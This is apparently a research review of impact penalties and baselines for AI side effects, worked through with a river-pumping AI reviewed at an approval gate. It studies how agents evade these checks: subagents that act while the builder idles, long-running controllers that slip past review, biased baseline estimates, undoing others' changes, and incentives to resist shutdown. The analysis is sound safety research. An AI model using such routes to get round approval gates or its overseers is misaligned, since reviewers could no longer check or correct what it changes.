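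Shah's own version discounts later rewards and penalties by a factor γ per step, so the cancellation is incomplete. Apart from a constant that depends only on the starting state, the total penalty is the discounted sum of (1 − γ) × *V*(*s*) over the states the AI passes through. Shah concluded that the penalty discourages the AI from reaching good states in proportion to how good they are for its task, which is closer to making it settle for less than to measuring its impact.

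The result depends on its conditions:

- If the value falls and rises again, a penalty on gains doesn't cancel. Going from 10 to 14, back to 10 and up to 14 again costs 8, although the net gain is 4. Counting losses as well, as Turner and colleagues do, brings the cost to 12.
- If the world changes by itself, the AI pays only for the difference it makes at each step. An AI that merely holds its position while everything around it declines pays every time. An AI that sets off a slow process may escape most of the charge. Vika (2020), in *Tradeoff between desirable properties for baseline choices in impact measures*, gives the example of a vase dropped from a high-rise building, which by the time it lands was going to break anyway.
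- The weight on the charge has to stay constant.

Turner and colleagues divide their penalty by the no-op total, so an AI that gains ability in small steps gets a lower total penalty than one that gains the same ability all at once. If an AI's ability rises a thousandfold in one step, the penalty before weighting is 999. If it rises by 2% at a time, the same growth takes 349 steps with a penalty of 0.02 each, or about 7 in total. Turner and colleagues also allow dividing by the penalty for some mild reference action, which may avoid the problem if that action's penalty doesn't grow along with the AI's ability.

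Shah also considered dividing each gain by what the AI would lose by doing nothing at that moment. Along the best route to the AI's goal, those two numbers are equal apart from discounting, so every step gets the same penalty, however little it changes. The total penalty therefore depends on the number of steps, not their impact.

### A price on every step is not a ceiling

Even a penalty that applies in full to every step, however small, doesn't limit the total impact. Under Krakovna and colleagues' formula, any step whose reward exceeds its penalty is worth taking. At the earlier rate of 3 points for each percentage point of lost flow, a 2% plan has a penalty of 6 points. If each plan's reward is 7 points, the AI gains a point every month, and after 35 months it has received 245 points in rewards, lost 210 in penalties and taken half the river.

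A higher penalty doesn't produce a sensible stopping point either. The AI still carries out all 35 plans at 3.4 points per percentage point, and carries out none at 3.6. As long as every plan has the same benefit and the same penalty, no penalty rate will make it stop after 11. In practice the later plans might bring less benefit, as the towns' most urgent needs are met, and then the AI would stop somewhere in between. But that point would depend on how much the towns benefit from more water, which has no particular connection to how much the river can lose.

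Naiff and Goel describe the usual way to set the weight, which is to start so high that the AI does nothing, then lower the weight until it completes the task, hopefully without causing harm. They warn that this assumes a smooth transition from "safe and ineffective" to "harmful and effective", and that the usable range in between may be unstable or hard to find. The river with constant rewards has no such range. The problem is also easy to miss in testing, because a one-month trial at 3.4 points would show a useful plan and a 2% reduction.

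The outcome changes if the AI loses points every month for its whole distance from the inaction baseline. It then loses about 6 points a month for pumps installed in month one, or 210 points over the 35 months, for a plan that earned 7. If the penalties end after month 35, only a plan in the last month is worth carrying out. Under the stepwise baseline, the AI loses no points for the pumps from the second month on, although they are still taking water.

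## How do past actions disappear into the baseline?

The pumps drop out of the penalty after a month because the stepwise baseline starts again from the latest state at every step, regardless of how the world reached that state. Krakovna, who posts on LessWrong as Vika, counts this as a practical advantage, since the inaction baseline requires a record of how many steps have gone by. The drawback is that each action counts only when the AI takes it, and the comparison treats any later consequences as something that would have happened anyway. A single approved plan can therefore change the world as much as a long series of small ones.

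### A vase on a conveyor belt

Krakovna and colleagues illustrate the problem with an agent that puts a vase on a conveyor belt. Suppose the vase falls off the end two steps later and breaks. When the agent acts, the vase is on the belt in the actual world and on its shelf in the baseline, but it is intact in both. From the next step on, the vase is on the belt in the baseline too, so it breaks in both, and the agent is not penalized for breaking it.

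Measuring the agent's abilities, as relative reachability and attainable utility do, doesn't help here. While the vase is on the belt, the agent could still take it off, so its ability to end up with an intact vase has hardly changed. At the last moment when a rescue is possible, the agent loses the vase whether it does nothing or does something other than rescue it.

The same thing can happen on the river. Suppose the AI's January plan is to sign a contract for a canal that will open in July and divert 10% of the water. In January the flow is the same with or without the contract, so the plan passes. When the canal opens in July, the baseline for any July plan already includes it, so the 10% diversion never appears in a review.

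### Inaction rollouts

Krakovna and colleagues' remedy is to compare two forecasts, where the simple stepwise baseline compares two moments. For the vase, it works as follows:

1. Start from the actual state, with the vase on the belt, and forecast what happens if the agent does nothing from then on. The vase is intact now and after one step, and broken from the second step onward.
2. Start from the stepwise baseline, with the vase on its shelf, and forecast in the same way. The vase stays intact.
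3. Compare the forecasts step by step, giving later steps less weight, and charge the agent at once for the difference.

Each forecast is an inaction rollout. If *V* is the value of a state, the rollout value of a state is

(1 − γ) × (*V* now + γ × *V* after one step + γ² × *V* after two steps + …)

where γ is a number below 1, and the factor (1 − γ) makes the weights add up to 1. Let *V* be 1 when the vase is intact and 0 when it is broken, and let γ be 0.9. The baseline's rollout value is 1. The actual state's is 0.1 × (1 + 0.9), or 0.19. The agent therefore pays for a deviation of 0.81 when it puts the vase on the belt, two steps before anything breaks.

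Turner and colleagues also look ahead, but they compare the forecasts at a single later moment. This is easier to compute but misses whatever happens after that moment. Adding up all the later steps avoids the cut-off but gives distant harms less weight, because a lasting harm that begins *n* steps ahead counts for only γⁿ of its full size. With γ at 0.99 and monthly steps, a river that runs dry in 20 years counts about 9% as much as one that runs dry today.

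For an approval gate, a rollout means forecasting the world in each later month if the plan goes ahead and the AI does nothing else. The canal contract then shows a 10% reduction in January and fails the 2% test. This result depends on the accuracy of the forecast. In their experiments, Krakovna and colleagues gave the agent a perfect model of what happens if it does nothing, but the lightweight language models that Chen and colleagues tested were poor at predicting where a plan would lead.

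### An open door and a red light

The rollout works for the vase because the agent leaves it alone after putting it on the belt, so the forecast matches what happens. In many tasks, though, the agent has more to do, so the forecast describes a future that the agent could still prevent.

Vika's post gives the example of an agent that opens its front door to go to a shop. Every later baseline then contains an open door, so the agent has no reason to close it. Lindner and colleagues add a wind that will blow in and knock over a vase. Suppose the penalty for losing the vase is 10 points. With rollouts, the agent receives this penalty when it opens the door, because the forecast includes the door staying open and the vase falling. The agent keeps the penalty whether or not it then closes the door.

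The agent may even get a larger penalty for closing the door than for leaving it open. The stepwise baseline compares closing the door with leaving it open, so closing it counts as saving a vase. A measure that counts only losses gives no penalty for this, but the agent still gets to the shop sooner if it leaves the door open. A measure that also counts gains, like Turner and colleagues', would add a penalty of up to 10 points. An agent that closes the door could then be penalized 20 points in total, compared with 10 for one that leaves it open. Undoing one's own effects is not always good, but nobody would object to closing the door.

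The other example in Vika's post has higher stakes. An agent has to drive along a straight road from A to B, where it earns its reward. Once the agent accelerates, the car keeps its speed unless the agent does something. Further along is a red light where a pedestrian is crossing. To avoid hitting the pedestrian, the agent has to stop and then accelerate again.

With the stepwise baseline and rollouts, the agent is penalized for the pedestrian's death when it first accelerates, whether or not it later stops, because the rollout predicts that the car will continue through the light. Once the car is moving, running the light is what happens if the agent does nothing, so running it adds no penalty, while stopping probably does. If the reward at B was large enough to make the agent set off, the penalty gives it no reason to brake. Under the inaction baseline, the car is still parked at A and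 the pedestrian is alive, so hitting the pedestrian counts in full and the agent has a reason to stop.

In the comments on the post, Armstrong took the example as evidence that an impact measure needs some knowledge of what things mean, since a dead pedestrian is bad and a pigeon taking flight is fine. Krakovna replied that the deviation measure should make that distinction, and that the example is about the agent having no reason to undo an effect, whatever the effect is. I think Krakovna is right, because a better measure of how bad the death is would only raise the penalty for setting off and would still add no penalty at the light.

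Another commenter asked whether an impact measure should judge the baseline itself, since "what would happen anyway" is sometimes terrible. Krakovna answered that the baseline describes what happens by default and is meant to filter out effects the agent didn't cause. If a person dies while an AI sits unused, the death is not part of the AI's impact. That defence works for a baseline in which the AI never acted. In the moving car example, the agent caused what happens by default, but the stepwise baseline still filters it out.

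An approval gate has a further weakness here because it tests only what the AI proposes. Leaving a door open is not a plan, so it never comes up for review. If the reviewer forecasts that the door will stay open, they can either refuse the trip or approve it, and once they approve it they have no later chance to require the AI to close the door. The AI could submit the whole trip as one plan, including closing the door, and the reviewer could then approve it on condition that the AI carries out every part.

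### When doing nothing means a crash

Rollouts assume that the AI does nothing after the action under review. Lindner and colleagues point out that if an agent wants to jump, the forecast includes the jump but no preparation for landing. The assumption causes the most trouble when the AI continuously controls something.

Krakovna and colleagues describe an agent driving on a winding road, where doing nothing at any point means a crash. The agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car, because the coffee would also have spilled in the crash. Krakovna later described the opposite error, in which using rollouts can penalize the agent repeatedly for steering, although steering keeps the car on the road. At each bend, the car is forecast to leave the road a little further on if the agent steers than if it doesn't, and a measure that counts any difference will penalize the agent for this.

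Suppose an AI operates the gates of a dam, and leaving them unadjusted for a month would let the reservoir overflow and flood 100 houses. Compared with that baseline, a plan that floods 40 houses counts as saving 60, even if another plan would have flooded none. An approval check that tests only for losses relative to the baseline would pass the plan that floods 40.

It would help to define doing nothing better, for example as following the road, but Krakovna and colleagues note that this is hard to do for tasks in general. Lindner and colleagues suggest having experts design a policy known to be safe, which takes time and isn't always feasible. TurnTrout suggested training a "dumber" policy to represent what normally happens. Lindner and colleagues also propose replacing inaction with a forecast based on the agent's own current policy. The forecast would then include the jumper landing and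 the driver steering, but a reviewer would have to trust a prediction of what the AI will do next.

Starting from a fixed date doesn't always solve this either. If an AI takes over a moving car from a human driver, the inaction baseline also ends in a crash.

### An agent that builds another agent

Armstrong published a series of posts in early 2020 about a more deliberate way for actions to disappear into the baseline. An AI, the builder, builds a second agent, the helper, and then does nothing.

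Armstrong's *Appendix* sets this up in a grid world. The builder earns a reward if a robot presses a blue button at the far end of a long corridor. The corridor has alcoves with teleporters, and a robot that reaches one can teleport anywhere from then on, which represents becoming very powerful. To discourage this, the designer uses an attainable utility penalty with one auxiliary goal, standing on a red button that a robot can reach only by teleporting. The designer penalizes the builder for moving closer to a teleporter, which makes that goal easier, and for moving away, which makes it harder. If the penalty is heavy enough, the builder zigzags down the corridor, always two moves from a teleporter, and presses the blue button without teleporting.

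The penalty works so far, but it fails if the builder can assemble a helper from parts lying nearby. The builder stays two moves from a teleporter while it works, and its quickest way to the red button is still to go there itself, so building incurs no penalty. The builder then stops for good, and the helper walks to a teleporter, jumps to the blue button and collects the reward.

The reason is in the definition of the stepwise baseline. *Stepwise inaction and non-indexical impact measures* gives the general argument. If the builder takes the no-op, the actual state and the baseline are the same,

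*s*ₜ = *s*ₜ⁽ᵗ⁻¹⁾

and the distance between a state and itself is zero. This is true whatever the deviation measure, and it stays true while the helper rebuilds the world. (If the world is partly random, the two states can differ by chance, but that difference has nothing to do with the helper.) Without rollouts, the only penalty left is for the act of building.

### Can rollouts catch the helper?

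In the comments on that post, Krakovna replied that this is a delayed effect, which the stepwise baseline misses even when no second agent is involved. Rollouts are meant to catch such effects. The builder really does nothing after building, so a rollout from that moment forecasts what the helper will do, and the builder is penalized for it in advance.

Krakovna agreed that rollouts wouldn't catch the helper in Armstrong's grid world, because the auxiliary goal counts only the builder's own presence on the red button and the helper never goes there anyway. A designer could choose auxiliary goals that the helper is bound to achieve, such as Krakovna's example of reaching any state except the one just before the helper existed. Nothing changes unless the builder makes a helper, so the goal is achieved only when there is a helper, and the builder is then penalized.

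That works if the world stays the same when the agent does nothing. Krakovna required that doing nothing must not achieve the auxiliary goal, which is hard to ensure outside a grid world. A river enters a new state every month whether or not anyone builds anything, so the example goal would be achieved in both forecasts, and comparing them would not reveal the helper. The designer would need goals tied to the things a helper might change.

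Armstrong replied that penalizing an agent for building a helper isn't enough to deter it, because that penalty has to be larger than the penalty for the alternatives. Designers want the AI to do something useful, so they will set the penalty's weight low enough to allow it. The agent is penalized only once, when it builds the helper, and the helper can control the outcome finely enough to keep that penalty small. Krakovna agreed that the comparison matters and added a reason why building might incur the smaller penalty. An agent driving on a winding road is penalized for every turn of the wheel, while an agent that builds a driver is penalized only for what the driver ends up changing. Krakovna called this a general fault of rollouts that still needs fixing.

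In *(In)action rollouts*, Armstrong also argued that a clever helper could avoid the penalty altogether. Attainable utility measures ability by forecasting how well the builder would do if it did nothing for some turns and then pursued an auxiliary goal as well as it could. In reality, the builder never pursues that goal. It can therefore program the helper to adjust the result to what it would have been without a helper if the builder ever starts on the auxiliary goal, and to act without restriction otherwise. Krakovna doubted that a helper could manage this for every goal and every waiting time unless it did nothing at all. Armstrong replied that the helper only has to recognise early which case it is in, and that the builder could signal this with some tiny action that has almost no downside.

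The commenter Gurkenglas found the flaw in a version of this trick. The signal is itself an action, so the rollouts compare signalling with not signalling. The helper runs all over the grid in one forecast and keeps still in the other, so the builder is penalized for the difference when it signals. Armstrong corrected the argument, and the fullest version, *Subagents and impact measures, full and fully illustrated*, acknowledges that the trick fails when the rollouts assume inaction. In that case the builder really is inactive, so the helper cannot tell the forecast from reality. The rollouts then amount to an inaction baseline from the moment of building.

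This is a substantial concession, but it leaves a gap that the inaction baseline shares. In another of Armstrong's grids, the builder starts eight moves from the red button, and the penalty applies whenever it could get there faster than that. The short route to the blue button takes 9 turns but passes close to the red one, so the builder has to take a 28-turn route to avoid the penalty. A helper can take the short route without any penalty, because its position doesn't change how fast the builder could reach the red button. If building the helper takes fewer than 19 turns, the builder does better by sending it. The penalty was meant to stop the AI from gaining the power to press the red button, but with a helper it only stops the button from being pressed.

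Armstrong thinks that including the helper's abilities in the measure would require a general definition of a second agent, which may not exist. If the builder sends a boulder rolling past the red button, it makes no sense to ask what the boulder could do if it wanted to press the button, and a robot with a fixed program is not clearly different. Krakovna thought a designer needs to identify only the state before the helper existed.

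The gap closes if the measure describes the world, not what any particular agent can do. Armstrong shows that with the inaction baseline and a long list of facts about the world, like the one Armstrong and Levinstein proposed, building a helper makes no difference, because its effects count just as the builder's would. The river's flow is such a measure, since a pump lowers it no matter who runs the pump. A rollout of the flow therefore includes the helper's pumping, as long as the forecast correctly predicts what the helper will do.

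### Plans that leave something running

This can happen without a scheming AI, because many ordinary plans install something that keeps acting after the review, such as a scheduled program, a supply contract or an automatic controller. Suppose the AI's only plan for the river is to install a controller that opens one more pump each month, and each pump takes 2% of the water that reaches it. In the first month the flow falls by 2%, and the plan passes. The AI proposes nothing more, so the gate has nothing else to test. With constant rainfall, the river loses 50.7% of its flow in 35 months, as much as it lost to 35 separate plans, which at least gave a reviewer 35 chances to notice.

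A single review finds more of the reduction the further ahead it forecasts. A one-month forecast shows a 2% reduction, a twelve-month forecast 21.5%, and a 35-month forecast the full 50.7%. The reviewer can forecast to the end of a fixed-term contract, but software that runs until someone stops it has no set end date.

A stepwise baseline may make the damage harder to reverse. After 35 months, that baseline is a river at 49.3 units with the controller still running. A plan to remove all the pumps at once would more than double the flow, so a gate that limits change in either direction would reject it, even though the same gate approved the controller.

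*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2026) keeps the stepwise inaction baseline and deals with helpers separately. It treats starting a new process as an explicit action, lists every running sub-agent in the state description, and requires each sub-agent to inherit the safety objectives of the AI that started it. The sub-agent is then penalized for its own actions, and the AI that started it gains nothing by going idle. Inheritance can work for copies of an AI, but a contract or a simple pump controller can't inherit objectives, so the review of the plan that creates it has to cover its effects.

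Nayebi also proves that no general procedure can decide whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever misbehave. A check over a fixed number of steps is possible and can be fairly quick. A reviewer can therefore hope to vouch for an installed process for a year, but not for as long as it might run.

This is a reason to make approvals expire when the forecast does. Expiry also changes what happens if no one acts. Suppose the controller's approval lapses after twelve months, its pumps then stop, and the river recovers at once. In month 13, the baseline is a river at 100 units, and renewing the controller would leave about 77. The renewal fails because the stepwise comparison now includes the 23% reduction. If the approval instead renews automatically, doing nothing keeps the pumps running, the controller is never reviewed again, and switching it off becomes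 the plan that needs approval.

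## What does a fixed baseline get wrong?

A reviewer using a fixed baseline would have caught the pump controller on the river. The river carried 100 units before the controller and would still carry 100 without it, so either baseline shows the full 50.7% reduction after 35 months. But the starting-state baseline also counts other people's changes to the river as deviations, which gives an AI a reason to block them. Researchers call this *interference*. The inaction baseline counts the results of the AI's own work as deviations for as long as they last, even if people asked for that work. This can give the AI a reason to undo the work once it has collected its reward, which researchers call *offsetting*.

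### A sushi dish and a vase

Krakovna and colleagues built a grid world to show each problem. In the Sushi world, a conveyor belt moves one square after every action, carrying a dish toward a hungry person who will eat it. The agent's only task is to reach a goal square, which earns 50 points and takes the same number of steps whether or not it knocks the dish off the belt on the way. But the dish was uneaten when the agent started, so eating it counts as an irreversible loss against the starting-state baseline, and the agent can prevent that loss by pushing the dish off the belt.

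In the Vase world, a conveyor belt carries a vase that will break if it reaches the end. The agent earns 50 points for taking the vase off, and the episode lasts 20 steps. The vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing, so it is broken in the inaction baseline. After the rescue, the agent is penalized at every remaining step because the intact vase differs from that baseline. It keeps its 50 points either way, so its best move is to put the vase back and let it break.

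### What the early tests found

Krakovna and colleagues trained an agent in these worlds by tabular Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of how well each action turns out in each state. They combined each of the starting-state, inaction and stepwise inaction baselines with each of three deviation measures: relative reachability, attainable utility, and unreachability, which measures only how hard it would be to get back to the baseline. They also varied whether states that take longer to reach count for less (discounting), and whether gains count as well as losses.

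Each agent trained for 10,000 episodes, exploring less and less over the first 9,000 and not at all in the last 1,000. For every combination, the researchers tried eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300 and kept the best. Scores are averages over 20 random seeds, where 1 means the desired behaviour and 0 means the undesired one.

In the Sushi world, relative reachability and attainable utility scored 0 with the starting-state baseline, worse than the 0.8 scored by an agent with no penalty. No choice of weight could have helped, because interfering took no extra steps and even a tiny penalty was enough to make the agent interfere. Every penalty that used the inaction or stepwise baseline scored close to 1. Unreachability avoided interference even with the starting-state baseline, but only because the agent could never restore the starting state, so the penalty stayed at its maximum and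 had no influence on what the agent did.

The Vase world gave the opposite pattern. All the penalties did well with the starting-state baseline, in which the vase is intact, and with the stepwise baseline. With the inaction baseline, the discounted versions of unreachability and relative reachability scored 0, as did every version that counted both gains and losses. The discounted attainable utility penalty that counted only losses sometimes avoided offsetting, which the researchers attributed to incomplete learning.

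Undiscounted relative reachability that counted only losses did not lead to offsetting. An agent that has rescued the vase can always put it back, so it can still reach every state it could have reached before, and the rescue gets no penalty. With discounting, the rescue leaves the agent a few steps further from the states with a broken vase, and the measure counts that as a loss. So the inaction baseline doesn't produce offsetting on its own, but the version that avoids it also gave the AI's pumping from the river a penalty of zero.

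Turner and colleagues tested attainable utility in five grid worlds, each with a side effect to avoid. The agent could shove a crate into a corner where nobody could get it out, bump into a pacing person, disable an off switch, put a rescued vase back on its belt, or stop a pallet on its way to a person. It earned 1 point for its task, and a hidden score fell by 2 if it caused the side effect. The agents with a penalty planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Changing one design choice at a time gave these results:

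| Penalty | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise inaction, gains and losses | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Starting state, gains and losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| Inaction, gains and losses | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
| Stepwise inaction, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| Relative reachability (inaction, losses only) | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |
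| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |

The two papers agree about interference and offsetting but not about the off switch. Krakovna and colleagues found that agents with a starting-state baseline left the switch alone under every penalty they tested, whereas Turner and colleagues' starting-state agent disabled it. The difference may come from how each test represents shutdown. Krakovna and colleagues note that one of their off-switch results does not hold in another test world, where an interruption leaves the agent stuck instead of ending the episode.

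Only the stepwise baseline passed all five tests, which helps explain why later work adopted it. The tests were good at finding the faults of fixed baselines, but they could not have found cumulative drift, because the episodes lasted at most 20 steps and none of the worlds contained a series of small changes that added up.

In 2020 the same DeepMind group, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, replaced the penalty with a reward for staying able to carry out tasks that somebody might set later. Their paper, *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, also defines interference exactly. An agent has an incentive to interfere if, with the current task's reward removed and only the reward for future ability left, any behaviour scores higher than the default, such as doing nothing.

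Without a baseline, an agent with this reward took the sushi off the belt in every episode, because a future task might involve the dish. The researchers then had the agent count a future task only to the extent that it would also have been achievable if the agent had done nothing since the start. This stopped the interference. When a neural network estimated the reward, the same change reduced interference from 0.64 to 0.05 times per episode. The researchers also proved that this inaction baseline removes the incentive to interfere in a world without chance events. They had earlier favoured the stepwise baseline, but now recommended running the baseline from the start because the stepwise version misses some delayed effects.

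### Newer evidence from language-model agents

Recent work on language-model agents addresses these faults only indirectly. The closest parallel to interference is in OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model since replaced by newer ones. OpenAI reports that its Codex models were more likely to attempt actions that destroy data when they encountered edits the user had made during the models' work. OpenAI responded by training the model alongside a simulated user who made conflicting edits, and rewarding the model when it did not revert them.

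This resembles the sushi agent's behavior, since in both cases an agent undoes a change somebody else made. The cause could be different, because no penalty tied these models to a baseline, and a model may take an unfamiliar edit for a mistake. The remedy doesn't use a baseline either. It rewards one specific kind of restraint, so it may not carry over to other people's changes outside the code.

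Other recent papers apply penalties to agents without testing a fixed baseline. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) penalizes each action of a language-model agent according to how differently a group of overseers scores it from a default such as doing nothing or deferring. The comparison restarts at each step, which avoids interference and offsetting but sets no limit on the total. *RLVP* (2026) uses no baseline world and penalizes bad actions that a program can check, such as running a destructive command. Agents trained on the penalty alone, with no reward for results, fell into what the paper calls an inaction trap and never completed a task.

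### Interference and offsetting at an approval gate

An approval gate imposes no running penalty, but a fixed baseline can still lead it to the wrong verdicts. Suppose a reviewer compares the outcomes of two plans for the sushi restaurant with the starting state. One plan goes straight to the goal and leaves the dish for the diner, and the other pushes the dish off the belt on the way. The harmless plan fails because the diner eats the dish, which changes the world from its starting state. The interfering plan passes because the dish is not eaten.

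A cap on total change also gives an AI a reason to undo other people's changes, because that makes room for its own. Suppose there is no drought in month three, but an upstream town starts drawing 10% of the river. The figures are the same as with the drought, so a gate that caps the reduction since the start at 20% allows five of the AI's plans and refuses the sixth. The AI then proposes closing the town's new channel. This plan passes because it brings the river closer to its starting state, and it leaves room under the cap for six more pumping plans.

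The inaction baseline doesn't prevent this. It includes the town's channel, so the river would carry 90 units without the AI, and the 20% cap sets a floor of 72. With the channel open, 11 pumping plans meet that floor, and 16 do when it is closed. In both cases the reviewer sees a single number, in which water taken from the town cancels out water taken by the AI's pumps. A reviewer who tracked the town's supply separately would see the loss, but without that check the AI can gain room to pump by taking water from other people.

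An AI that has reached its limit could also use offsetting to make room for a more valuable plan, by shutting down the pumps from an early one. This seems sensible if the town no longer needs those pumps. If the town still needs them, the AI has completed a task, received credit for it and then undone it, as with the vase.

### Should an AI undo its own effects?

Krakovna came to think that the field had been too critical of offsetting, in which an agent undoes the effects of its own actions. In a 2020 post on baselines, Krakovna argues that whether an agent should offset an effect depends on whether the effect is part of the task. An agent that opens the door to go shopping should close it, because opening it was only a means, but an agent told to rescue a vase should not then let it break. The stepwise baseline removes the incentive for both kinds of offsetting.

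Krakovna proposed keeping the inaction baseline, which allows the agent to undo any of its effects, and relying on the task reward to protect what the task achieved. The designer would reward the agent in every state where the task is done, instead of once at the moment of success. Suppose the agent loses half a point per step in penalties for having rescued the vase, and 16 steps remain. If it gets a single reward of 50 points for the rescue, it comes out 8 points ahead by putting the vase back. If it instead earns one point for each step with the vase intact, putting the vase back avoids 8 points of penalties but loses 16 points of reward, so the vase stays safe. Krakovna argues that a reward can't be expected to list everything an agent should not do, but it should at least describe what the agent is supposed to achieve.

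Lindner and colleagues have three objections to this:

- States in which the task is done can have bad side effects of their own. A reward large enough to stop the agent undoing its work may also be large enough to make it ignore those effects.
- Many tasks have no single finished state and earn rewards bit by bit along the way.
- An agent that keeps earning after it has finished has a reason to avoid being switched off.

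The first objection is right, but it applies to any impact penalty, since a large enough reward can always outweigh the penalty. The second objection matters less for a lasting service, such as water supply, where the reward already stops if the AI removes the pumps. It matters more for work made up of many separate jobs. For example, an agent that closes support tickets would need a reward that covers every ticket it has ever closed.

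The third objection seems the most serious for an AI that optimises its reward, because the result is a system that resists shutdown rather than a wasted vase. A designer might try to keep the reward the same whether or not the agent is running, as long as the vase stays intact. That would weaken the incentive to resist shutdown, unless the vase needs guarding. The objection mostly doesn't apply at an approval gate, because no reward is involved and a reviewer can make it a condition of approval that the work stays done.

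Lindner and colleagues suggest separating the two kinds of undoing by cause and effect. The designer uses a causal diagram to mark everything that results from reaching the goal, and forbids the agent to tamper with it. The vase is unbroken because the agent took it off the belt, so the agent has to leave it intact. The open door isn't a result of reaching the shop, so the agent may close it. This method needs a reliable diagram, and Lindner and colleagues say that extending it to tasks without a clear goal is an open problem.

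Marklund and colleagues point out that research on side effects uses the baseline to measure impact and restrain behaviour, whereas they use it as a standard of performance. Under their definition, only an outcome worse than the baseline counts against the agent. An agent that saves a vase has nothing to offset, because a saved vase is better than a broken one. However, somebody has to decide which outcomes are better, a judgement that researchers working on impact measures set out to avoid.

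How long ago the change happened also matters. Naiff and Goel think an incentive to undo short-lived effects is useful, and even an undesirable incentive to undo effects may do little damage over a short period. Undoing old changes is more dangerous because people have made decisions that depend on them. Removing a pump in its first month returns the river to the state everyone expected. After ten years, a town may have built houses that rely on the water. The inaction baseline treats the two removals alike because both return the river to the same state.

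### Two histories that drift apart

Comparison with a fixed baseline also becomes less informative over time, because small differences can grow. Suppose a plan changes the world by one part in a million and the difference doubles every month. After one month it is two parts in a million, but after 20 months it is about as large as the quantity being measured. Naiff and Goel give the example of somebody lifting a finger, which slightly alters the weather, which delays a conception by a few seconds, so that a different person is born. By then almost everything differs between the two histories, so the comparison gives very little information about the plan.

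The stepwise baseline restarts the comparison at every step, so the differences have less time to grow. Lindner and colleagues still raise the objection against both baselines, and a stepwise reviewer who uses long inaction rollouts has the same problem as a reviewer with a fixed baseline.

Lindner and colleagues think a strong penalty does less harm when the world is very sensitive only to unusual actions, such as firing a weapon, because the agent rarely needs them. The problem gets worse as the AI gets better at prediction, because it can foresee more of the distant consequences of everything it does. Making the AI worse at prediction would not be a good solution, because it needs predictions to avoid real harm.

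One partial remedy is to describe the world more coarsely, for example by counting customers instead of recording what each one buys. But a small disturbance can still change a whole region's weather, which even a coarse description would include. Describing only large objects can also go badly wrong. In an example that Naiff and Goel discuss, an AI finds that its actions have very slightly unbalanced the Earth, which will shift the orbits of the planets within a billion years. Measured by the mass displaced, killing every human would be a trivial change in comparison.

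Lindner and colleagues' more promising suggestion, taken from Armstrong and Levinstein, is to compare probabilities rather than particular histories. A plan may change whether it rains on a given Tuesday three years from now, but it hardly changes the chance of rain that day. In 2021, Lindner and colleagues knew of nobody who had turned this idea into a working penalty.

Probabilities suit an approval gate, which has to decide before anything happens, but they work less well for a running total. Suppose one year in ten brings a drought that cuts the river's flow from 100 units to 90, so the average flow without the AI is 99. In a drought year, a comparison with that average shows a reduction of about 9% even if the AI has done nothing. To separate the AI's effect from the weather's, the reviewer needs a baseline for the weather that actually occurred.

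### Estimating a world that nobody can observe

The starting-state baseline relies on a record of the first day, which goes out of date. Turner and colleagues mention that this baseline would penalize even the movement of a clock's hands. The inaction baseline stays up to date only if somebody keeps estimating what the world would be like without the AI, and that estimate depends on more guesses every year.

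In the 2020 experiments, the agents learned the inaction baseline by occasionally doing nothing and recording what followed. Where they had never tried this, they assumed that nothing would change. The results were similar to those from a perfect model. This method could work because the grid world restarted for tens of thousands of episodes, so the agents had many chances to see what happened when they did nothing from the start. A river can't be restarted, so if the AI pauses for a month, a reviewer learns what the river does without new plans, which is useful for the stepwise baseline, but not what the river would be like if the AI had never touched it.

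If the estimate of the flow without the AI picks up a random error of 1% each month, the errors partly cancel, so the total error is about 6% after 35 months and takes about 400 months to reach 20%. That is manageable for years for a gate that caps the total reduction at 20%. The stepwise gate is worse off at first, because a 1% error is already half of its 2% limit.

But forecasts are often wrong in a consistent direction. If the estimate of the flow without the AI falls 1% further below the truth every month, it will be 20% too low in less than two years. By then the AI could have taken a fifth of the river without any measured reduction. Nobody could find the mistake by measuring the river, because the flow without the AI can't be observed. An AI that supplies the estimate would therefore gain a lot from a small, steady bias.

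Vika's post suggests a way to avoid having to keep updating the estimate. The designer compares two forecasts once, at the start, one with the AI following its whole policy and one with it doing nothing. This needs a complete model of the world and of the AI's future behaviour. For the river, it would mean reviewing all 35 months of pumping on the first day, which is possible only if the AI knows in advance what it will propose.

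### When the world without the AI gets worse

A plan that floods 40 houses can look like a rescue when the alternative is an AI that stops adjusting a dam's gates. A fixed baseline sometimes avoids this problem. If human operators ran the dam before the AI took over, they would still be running it in a baseline where nobody installed the AI, so that baseline is a reasonable standard.

The result is different if the baseline is an AI that is installed but always takes the no-op, as in the experiments of Krakovna and colleagues. Then the reservoir overflows in the baseline too. After one month the baseline includes a flood, and after five years it may include an abandoned valley, so almost any way of running the dam would look like an improvement. A gate that checks only for losses against this baseline would get more lenient every year, without anyone changing its limit.

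In the 2020 paper, Krakovna and colleagues leave the choice of baseline policy to future work. Krakovna defends the default on the grounds that it filters out effects the agent didn't cause. That defence is reasonable when the AI was never involved, but it is weaker when the AI has replaced the people who used to prevent the harm, because the AI's arrival is then part of why doing nothing has become dangerous.

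A dangerous default also limits recent methods. Overman and Bayati prove that their system can keep the rate of bad outcomes below a chosen target. Their proof relies partly on a heavy enough penalty making the agent always choose the default action. If that action is harmful, choosing it gives no protection. This may matter little for a coding agent, which can usually stop and ask, but a lot for an AI that runs a dam.

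### An incentive for the AI to limit itself

Armstrong's post *Dynamic inconsistency of the inaction and initial state baseline* (2020) raises a different kind of objection, that these baselines can make an agent time-inconsistent. Such an agent would give up reward to restrict its own later choices. Armstrong considers this a fault because it lets the environment take reward from the agent and give nothing in return.

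Armstrong's example resembles the grid with the helper. A robot earns a reward for standing on a blue button. Its attainable utility penalty is based on how soon it could reach a red button, which is worth γⁿ from *n* moves away. The direct route to the blue button takes 8 moves and comes within 3 squares of the red one. A 46-move detour stays at least 7 squares from the red button.

Armstrong then lets the robot temporarily disable its own ability to move south, which takes no time. The robot needs to move south to reach the red button but not the blue one. Once it has blocked that move, walking past the red button no longer changes how soon the robot could press it. The robot is penalized once for the block and isn't penalized for the walk.

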